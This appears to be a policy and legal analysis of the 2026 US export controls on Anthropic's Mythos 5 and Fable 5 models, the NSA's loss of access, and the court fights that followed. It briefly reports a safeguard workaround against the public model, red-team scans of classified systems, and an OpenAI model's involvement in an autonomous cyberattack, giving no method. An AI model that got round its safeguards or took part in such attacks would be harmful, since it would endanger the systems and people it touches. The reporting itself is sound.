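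The dispute also occupied ONCD, which still had to give CISA instructions for Mythos Preview. On June 15, Sean Cairncross joined a meeting at the Commerce Department where officials and Anthropic's technical staff tried to negotiate a solution.

### The models outside the order

Harvard Law Review quotes the letter as applying to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Some accounts refer more loosely to Anthropic's "Mythos" models, which makes it sound as though CISA's copy was covered too.

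| Model | Who could use it before the order | Named in the letter? | After June 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 200 selected organisations, including parts of the US government | No | Still available to at least some of them, including CISA |
| Mythos 5 | Users who already had Mythos Preview | Yes | Disabled for all customers, according to Anthropic |
| Fable 5 | The public | Yes | Disabled for all customers |
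| Claude Opus 4.8 and other Claude models | The public | No | No change |

Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told Bloomberg that they still had Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Before the order, Anthropic had invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join Project Glasswing, but ENISA then learned that it would not get access.

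The Next Web concludes that the pattern follows the export rule, but the rule can't be the whole explanation because it did not apply to Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have planned to give ENISA the newer model, or it may have been unwilling to give any version of Mythos to a foreign agency while negotiating with Commerce. The company did not say how it decided who kept access.

Leaving out Mythos Preview is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's stated fear, because the model could already write working attacks and organisations in more than 15 countries were eligible to use it. Commerce restricted Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had vetted its users, which weakens the defence that Mythos Preview's users were vetted whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

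### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the fullest early version of the government's case, which came from Sacks. According to Sacks, a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail, and the result amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety and that the export control was a reluctant last resort.

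Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He testified that the decision rested on the government's own view of how dangerous it would be for the model to spread. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, which is also in the Commerce Department.

Kessler's answer leaves the timing of CAISI's evaluation unexplained. If the evaluation came before the launch, it is hard to see why the government allowed the launch. If it came afterwards, CAISI had at most three days, and less than one if Amazon's warning prompted it, since the letter followed Amazon's call in less than a day. A team that already knew the model might have confirmed a specific failure that quickly, but the government has published nothing that would let anyone check.

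Anthropic replied that the failure was narrow. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic argued that if Commerce applied the same standard to every developer, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

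More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. By June 23, more than 100 people had signed. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". Anthropic had given a different impression in April, when it reported how far Mythos Preview outdid its older models at attacking Firefox. Rival models had improved since then, so both claims may have been true when they were made, but the company's warnings made the government's fear easier to believe. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought that Anthropic had described its product as a weapon until a government believed it.

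Anthropic has the stronger argument, based on what is public. If GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, restricting one company's models would not have kept the ability from anyone's military intelligence. But a demonstration that finds minor flaws does not prove that the same failure could never expose serious ones, and only someone with the full technical report could judge that.

Even a serious failure of the public version's safeguards, the subject of Amazon's warning, would have been a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from American agencies. Anthropic had deliberately lifted some of those safeguards on Mythos 5 because defenders needed the capabilities the safeguards blocked.

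Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out "forever", and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But Lutnick was holding regular calls with Anthropic to seek a deal. The White House had also let CISA have Mythos Preview only days earlier, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were determined to keep Anthropic out of government.

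### Whether remote access is an export

When someone in London uses Fable 5, they send a question over the internet and get an answer back. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, never leave Anthropic's servers. Lawyers therefore doubted that Commerce could treat such use as an export.

BIS itself had taken the opposite view for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Together with the three opinions, the bill is a strong sign that BIS did not already have this power, although Congress sometimes passes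 a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

The rule for foreigners inside the United States is also difficult to apply to Fable 5 users, who see neither the model's weights nor its code. Giving a foreign person in the country controlled technology or source code counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country only if there is a "release". BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

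Commerce will probably answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover the finished program. By the same reasoning, it argues, a chat with a model should not count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible.

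Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. An answer containing a working attack might therefore count as an export by itself. But most of Fable 5's answers contained no such attack, so Commerce would have to argue that a total ban was necessary because the safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous ones. That argument would depend on the facts in dispute with Anthropic. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers.

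The two grounds Lutnick cited also had weaknesses. The military-intelligence rule is tied to a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but his letter covered every country. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent". Commerce could fairly say that a rule limited to listed countries is easy to evade, because a Chinese officer can open an account in a third country. That would be a good reason to write a new rule, but the existing one is still limited to the listed countries.

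Commerce had never used its power over emerging technologies in this way. In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the same section of the law requires (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told the hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one. His answer addressed the departments that normally review licence applications, but not public notice.

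The government had its strongest case for controlling the weights, which are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers and almost no customers, so American agencies could have kept using Mythos 5. It would also have denied access to the model to some of the people best able to repair its safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order struck down, as The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown reported. Anthropic had complied with the order and was negotiating. A court ruling would have come too late to help any agency that month.

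### Senator Warner's remark

The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him this.

The Economist quoted the remark on June 14, and few people noticed. About a week later it spread across social media as a story that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. On June 21 The Economist's defence editor, Shashank Joshi, corrected that story. He wrote that he had quoted Warner accurately but that the quotation had lost its context, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. A US official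 had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses it can fix.

An official, possibly the same one, told the Associated Press on June 23 that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing. Mythos had found certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

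The test was real and authorised, and the model quickly found flaws in highly sensitive systems. Nobody has confirmed "almost all", and "broke into" is probably wrong. The difference between finding a flaw and breaking in matters because an attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working attack, often while defenders are watching, whereas a security team can start repairs as soon as it has confirmed the flaw. Even the corrected account would have interested the civilian CIOs, because the intelligence agencies had tested classified networks in much the way the CIOs wanted to test their own.

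The model was probably Mythos Preview. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* names that model, and Mythos 5 had launched only two days before Warner spoke, though the NSA might have tried it before the launch.

### What the NSA lost

Lutnick had acted to keep the models away from foreign military intelligence. A week later, on June 19, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported the change, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The agency had been using Mythos since April and was working out a classified contract to continue.

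The official Joshi cited said the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The rule against foreign nationals does not explain the loss by itself, because security clearances generally go only to US citizens.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. Defense One says the lost model was Mythos 5 and the cause was the export controls. But Glasswing began with Mythos Preview, which the controls did not cover and which Cisco and Dragos still had. The red teams may have switched to Mythos 5 when Anthropic offered it to Glasswing partners on June 9, then lost it in the shutdown. If so, they should have been able to return to Mythos Preview, which would fit the remark about earlier versions. However, the official told Joshi that they no longer had access to Mythos, and did not mention an older version they could use.

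The date of the notice is also odd. Anthropic said it was disabling Mythos 5 for all users on June 12, so anyone at the NSA who reached it through the company's servers should have lost access that night. But analysts heard a week later that they would lose access. The NSA may have been running its own copy on a classified network, which Anthropic could not have switched off from outside. In that case, government lawyers or managers would have decided to stop using it. The notice may also have come late, or it may have concerned Mythos Preview instead.

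The headlines also differ on the cause. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026), first published on Nextgov/FCW on June 23, links the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Defense One's headline for the story instead cites limits imposed by the White House, which fits the timing better. The supply-chain risk designation dated from early March and had not stopped the NSA from using Mythos in April and May, whereas the analysts got their notice one week after the export order.

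How much work the loss interrupted is unknown. The sources mentioned "parts" of the agency and "some" analysts but gave no numbers. The NSA works with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. On June 22, three days after the analysts got their notice, the alliance warned that advanced AI could sharply change the threat from hackers within months. It said the models would speed up both attackers and defenders.

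## June 26 to December: restored access and the state of guidance

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored some users' access to Mythos 5 on June 26, two weeks after cutting it off, and dropped the export controls entirely on June 30. By early December, agencies had a new place to report software flaws, but still no public document specified which of their systems they could scan with Mythos, or under what safeguards.

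### The letter of June 26

Lutnick addressed his second letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had met him and other officials in the preceding days. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Dario Amodei stayed largely out of the talks, which reduced the friction.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A" or to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, said that more than 100 American institutions had been approved, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so its engineers could work on the model again.

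The agencies remain unnamed. Axios, in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and Bloomberg also reported on the letter after seeing it, but neither named an agency. Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", which fits CISA better than, say, the Department of Education. In another statement, which Mayer Brown quotes, the company referred to US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Whether the annex covered ordinary civilian departments or the Energy Department's national laboratories is unconfirmed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also mentions agencies but relies on Semafor, so Semafor's report is the only evidence that the list included any.

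Approving organisations by name makes more sense as a response to concerns about Anthropic's customers than to Amazon's warning, which was about the public model's safeguards. Semafor reported that US officials had also objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. About 200 organisations, some of them foreign, had access to Mythos before the shutdown. Restricting access to a list of about 100 American institutions removed that problem, but it also excluded everyone the government hadn't yet considered.

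The clause on foreign employees was of limited use to an agency on the list, because agencies employ mostly citizens but rely heavily on contractors. Read literally, the exemption covered an agency's own foreign employees but not a contractor's engineer on a work visa, unless the contractor was also on the list. A department that wanted an outside firm to check the model's findings would have had to ask whether the firm's foreign employees were covered, and the published extracts contain no answer.

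Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 as they were. He also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of approved entities "at any time", Axios reported. An agency could therefore have lost access to Mythos 5 within days of starting to scan with it, without any misconduct of its own, which made that access a poor basis for a scanning programme that takes months.

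The letter gave permission but, as far as anyone has reported, no instructions for users. Lutnick mentioned that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models, but he did not elaborate.

### The end of the controls

Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order four days later. In a letter to Brown dated June 30, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model or to give foreigners access to it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Anthropic restored Fable 5, the public model, worldwide on July 1, Fortune (2026) reported. Accounts that date the end of the controls to July 1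 are usually referring to that restoration.

In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government on protocols for AI, according to DW, drawing on a Reuters report of the letter. The company also trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the workaround Amazon's researchers had reported. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* says Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious such a workaround is.

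The filter is a plausible reason for letting the public model return, but it doesn't explain what had changed about Mythos 5, which vetted users had always used with some safeguards deliberately removed. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov/FCW that the controls had restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". He overstated this, because the order had also cut off ordinary users of Fable 5, but he was close to right about Mythos 5.

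The approved list had legal effect for four days. From July 1 Anthropic again chose who could use Mythos 5, as it had on June 9, and an agency that wanted the model needed the company's consent and had to be willing to go ahead. If ONCD or someone above it had been telling CIOs not to deal with Anthropic, as one CIO had complained, Lutnick's withdrawal of an export rule did not change that. Commerce could also try to impose new controls with another letter.

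### Whether the NSA got Mythos back

No public report has established whether the NSA analysts who lost Mythos in June regained access. Nextgov/FCW confirmed on June 30 that the agency had been using the latest version and was among the users the order affected, which supports the view that the analysts lost Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview. Nextgov/FCW also covered the return of access for users in general, but did not report whether the NSA's access was restored.

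There are decent reasons to think at least some of the analysts regained access. The order that had most likely caused the loss was no longer in effect. In May, the White House had wanted the NSA to keep using Anthropic's products and was negotiating a contract for that purpose. A source had also told Defense One that the agency might still have earlier versions under older arrangements, so the NSA may never have been entirely without a Mythos model.

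However, Lutnick had no power to lift the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. If NSA managers had stopped using the model because their lawyers were nervous about the designation, and took the export order as an opportunity to do so, the June 30 letter would not have reassured them. It is also not known whether the NSA and Anthropic ever signed the classified contract.

### Permission and instructions

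Most of the government and court actions that affected agencies in the second half of the year dealt with whether an agency could have a model.

| Measure | Permission to have a model | Instructions for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter, June 26 | Yes, for Mythos 5, at unnamed agencies on the approved list | None reported |
| End of the export controls, June 30 | Removed the licence requirement; Anthropic still chose who got Mythos 5 | None for agencies |
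| Gold Eagle clearinghouse, announced July 14 | No | Some, on reporting and ranking flaws |
| Framework for reviewing new models, August | Possibly, before a model's release; the text is secret | None known |
| GPT-5.6 through a cleared product, August | Yes, for a rival's model | Only the general rules for cloud services |
| California judgment, August 27 | Confirmed that civilian agencies could deal with Anthropic | None |
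| D.C. Circuit ruling, September 25 | Kept the Pentagon's exclusion in force | None |

In April, the federal CIO at OMB told agencies to expect more information "in the coming weeks", but twelve weeks later OMB had issued no memorandum on Mythos. The White House's list of OMB memoranda on July 9 had fifteen for the fiscal year. The two newest covered the switch to quantum-resistant encryption and the logs agencies keep of activity on their networks. The second would help an agency notice an intruder using a model like Mythos, but neither title suggests guidance for agencies running such a model themselves. No later OMB memorandum on the subject is publicly known.

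Agencies may have received guidance despite the missing memorandum, because OMB first raised the matter in an email and could have sent another. But an email would give a CIO little support if an inspector general asked years later why the department had shown its source code to an outside company's model.

CISA had a firmer duty because the June 2 order had given it until July 2 to ease agencies' access to such tools. CISA's June 10 directive had dealt only with patching. In late July, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, still listed access to tools among the order's 30-day tasks but cited nothing that fulfilled it. CISA may have advised departments privately, which would be reasonable for a tool that attackers also want, but nobody has described any such advice.

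CISA moved ahead with Mythos Preview anyway. In mid-June Nextgov/FCW reported that the agency had full access but no clear parameters from the White House, and by July 6 one of its teams was scanning other agencies' code. The team's own leadership may have decided whose code to scan and what to do with the results, which would be plausible for a team that tests government systems. Part of the scanning plan that officials had discussed in June therefore took effect without a published decision to adopt it.

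CISA is also the only civilian agency publicly reported to be using any version of Mythos to defend government systems. Nextgov/FCW said Anthropic was working to expand access across the government, and that the rollout had "at times been rocky". No department's CIO has been publicly named as a user of Mythos 5.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse for software flaws was the measure closest to instructions. The administration announced it as Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the order's deadline, but said it was already operating. Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

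The clearinghouse collects reports of flaws from government and industry, ranks them, and coordinates repairs. In its announcement, quoted by Inside Privacy, the White House promised to "reduce duplicative scanning efforts" and to send ranked information on threats and repairs to defenders in the federal government and in companies. The order had named industry as a partner in the clearinghouse but had not mentioned civilian agencies, which left their role in doubt in June. The announcement showed that they were at least meant to receive its output.

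Gold Eagle coordinates work on vulnerabilities but does not order companies to fix their products, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not specified who would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. It was housed in the Treasury, but that did not settle who would run it, because three other bodies were helping and CISA had most of the relevant experience.

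The serious question for agencies was who would read the data they submitted. A CIO needs to know this before deciding whether to send in a list of unrepaired flaws, and the participants included the NSA's parent department. In May, House members had asked ONCD for rules on sharing such findings, but the accounts of the launch do not include any.

In August CISA and the Treasury added a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps with validation, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Duplicates make extra work for manufacturers. If ten departments scan the same remote-access product with the same model, they may send its manufacturer ten slightly different descriptions of one flaw, and the engineers have to work out that these describe the same flaw before repairing anything. In the spring, when the reports were coming from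 one company, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

In the earlier example of a department with 200 suspected flaws, half were in its own benefits software and half in a commercial product. Gold Eagle gave the department a place to send the 100 in the commercial product and perhaps some help confirming them. The department still had to find its own programmers for the 100 in its benefits software. It would have found these suspected flaws only if someone had let it run the model or had run the model for it.

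Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first. Their view seems about right, since ranking flaws is useful and fairly easy, while repairing them depends on staff and old systems that a clearinghouse can't replace.

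Companies share information about threats with the government partly because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them legal protection when they do. K&L Gates warned that the law's core protections ran only to September 30. An agency can report a flaw without such protection, but it needs the manufacturer's cooperation to get a patch, and the manufacturer's lawyers might become more cautious if the protections lapsed.

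### The secret framework of August

The June 2 order had also called for a voluntary review of new models before release, with a deadline of August 1. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration finished the review framework and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. It then told the companies it would not publish the text. Chris McGuire, who studies technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling".

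The review uses a classified set of benchmarks, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). There is a fair case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what the government fears most. The reason for keeping the procedure secret too is much less clear. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported an industry objection that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

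Agencies had a similar difficulty. The framework may settle which federal offices share the government's early access, but a CIO can't use the answer without the text. In any case, the framework applies before a model's release, so it came too late for both Mythos models.

### How OpenAI's model reached agencies

A comparison with OpenAI suggests the wait was avoidable. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by August 4 agencies could use it through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had already passed the FedRAMP security check. That took under six weeks, even though one of OpenAI's advanced models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks before.

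GPT-5.6 reached agencies as a general product, so it is closer to Fable 5 than to Mythos 5, and an agency looking for the hardest flaws to find would still have preferred a model with fewer restrictions. But Anthropic had said in May that generally available models could find many flaws. The president had not told anyone to stop using OpenAI's models, and a CIO who had spent the spring waiting for Mythos could now start on the easier flaws with GPT-5.6.

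FedRAMP status also settles part of one question that usage guidance would have had to address, because it establishes how sensitive the data on a service may be. It doesn't cover which systems an agency should scan, who should check the findings, or whom to warn. The OpenAI route therefore also gave agencies mostly permission rather than guidance, but through an ordinary procedure that didn't require an official to add the agency to a list.

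### The California judgment

While agencies waited for guidance, the two court cases over Anthropic's exclusion went in opposite directions. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for the company, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for refusing to allow certain military uses of Claude, and that Pete Hegseth's action was "arbitrary and capricious", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her judgment in its headline.

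The judge's March findings had been provisional. A civilian CIO who had held back in case the injunction did not last now had a final judgment from the trial court, though a higher court could still reverse it. The judgment did not require anyone to buy anything or write guidance.

### The appeals court upholds the other designation

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's second designation, 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as had seemed likely after the May argument.

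The two courts were applying different statutes, and the wording probably accounts for much of their disagreement. The law before Judge Lin defines a supply-chain risk as something an "adversary" might do, and a supplier that openly limits its own product is hard to describe as an adversary. Section 4713, the law before the appeals court, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. The majority thought that the supplier's limits could count as such a risk.

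In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and on the fact that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also relied on a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation that was under way, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

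He also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the First Amendment claim failed because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The due-process claim failed because the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond.

The argument about restrictions has some force for a model that helps run an operation, where a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths, but less for a model that looks for bugs in software. If Mythos refuses to examine a file, the security team can examine it some other way. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a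 version of this complaint, arguing that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

The finding on notice is open to question too. Section 4713 normally requires an agency to warn the supplier and hear its reply before deciding, and lets the agency delay those steps only for an urgent national security interest. The Pentagon used that exception, yet its CIO gave components up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Perhaps only new contracts were urgent, but allowing up to six months of continued use weakens the case for acting before hearing from Anthropic.

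The removal deadline passed in early September, about three weeks before the ruling. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or made an exception for Mythos, which Emil Michael had treated since May as separate from Anthropic's other products.

### What agencies could buy by December

According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals judges delayed the formal effect of their decision. The delay gave Anthropic little relief because the designation had been in force throughout. Pentagon components still could not sign ordinary new contracts with the company, and defence contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it needed some kind of exception to pay for Mythos.

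Civilian agencies could still buy Anthropic's products, but the ruling made their access a little less secure. Any agency head can use Section 4713, so the secretary of a civilian department could in principle use it to exclude Anthropic too. The secretary would have to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available, and would normally have to hear the company first. Any challenge would go to the court that had just sided with the Pentagon. No civilian secretary is known to have tried this, but a CIO planning a three-year contract would have had reason to check the secretary's view of Anthropic.

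On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's petition accuses the majority of giving Hegseth "(and others)" "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Judge Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the petition's broader warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

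By November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and courts of appeals rarely agree to such rehearings, though a split panel and a conflicting judgment in California improve the odds. If Anthropic eventually wins, Pentagon offices could buy Mythos in the ordinary way.
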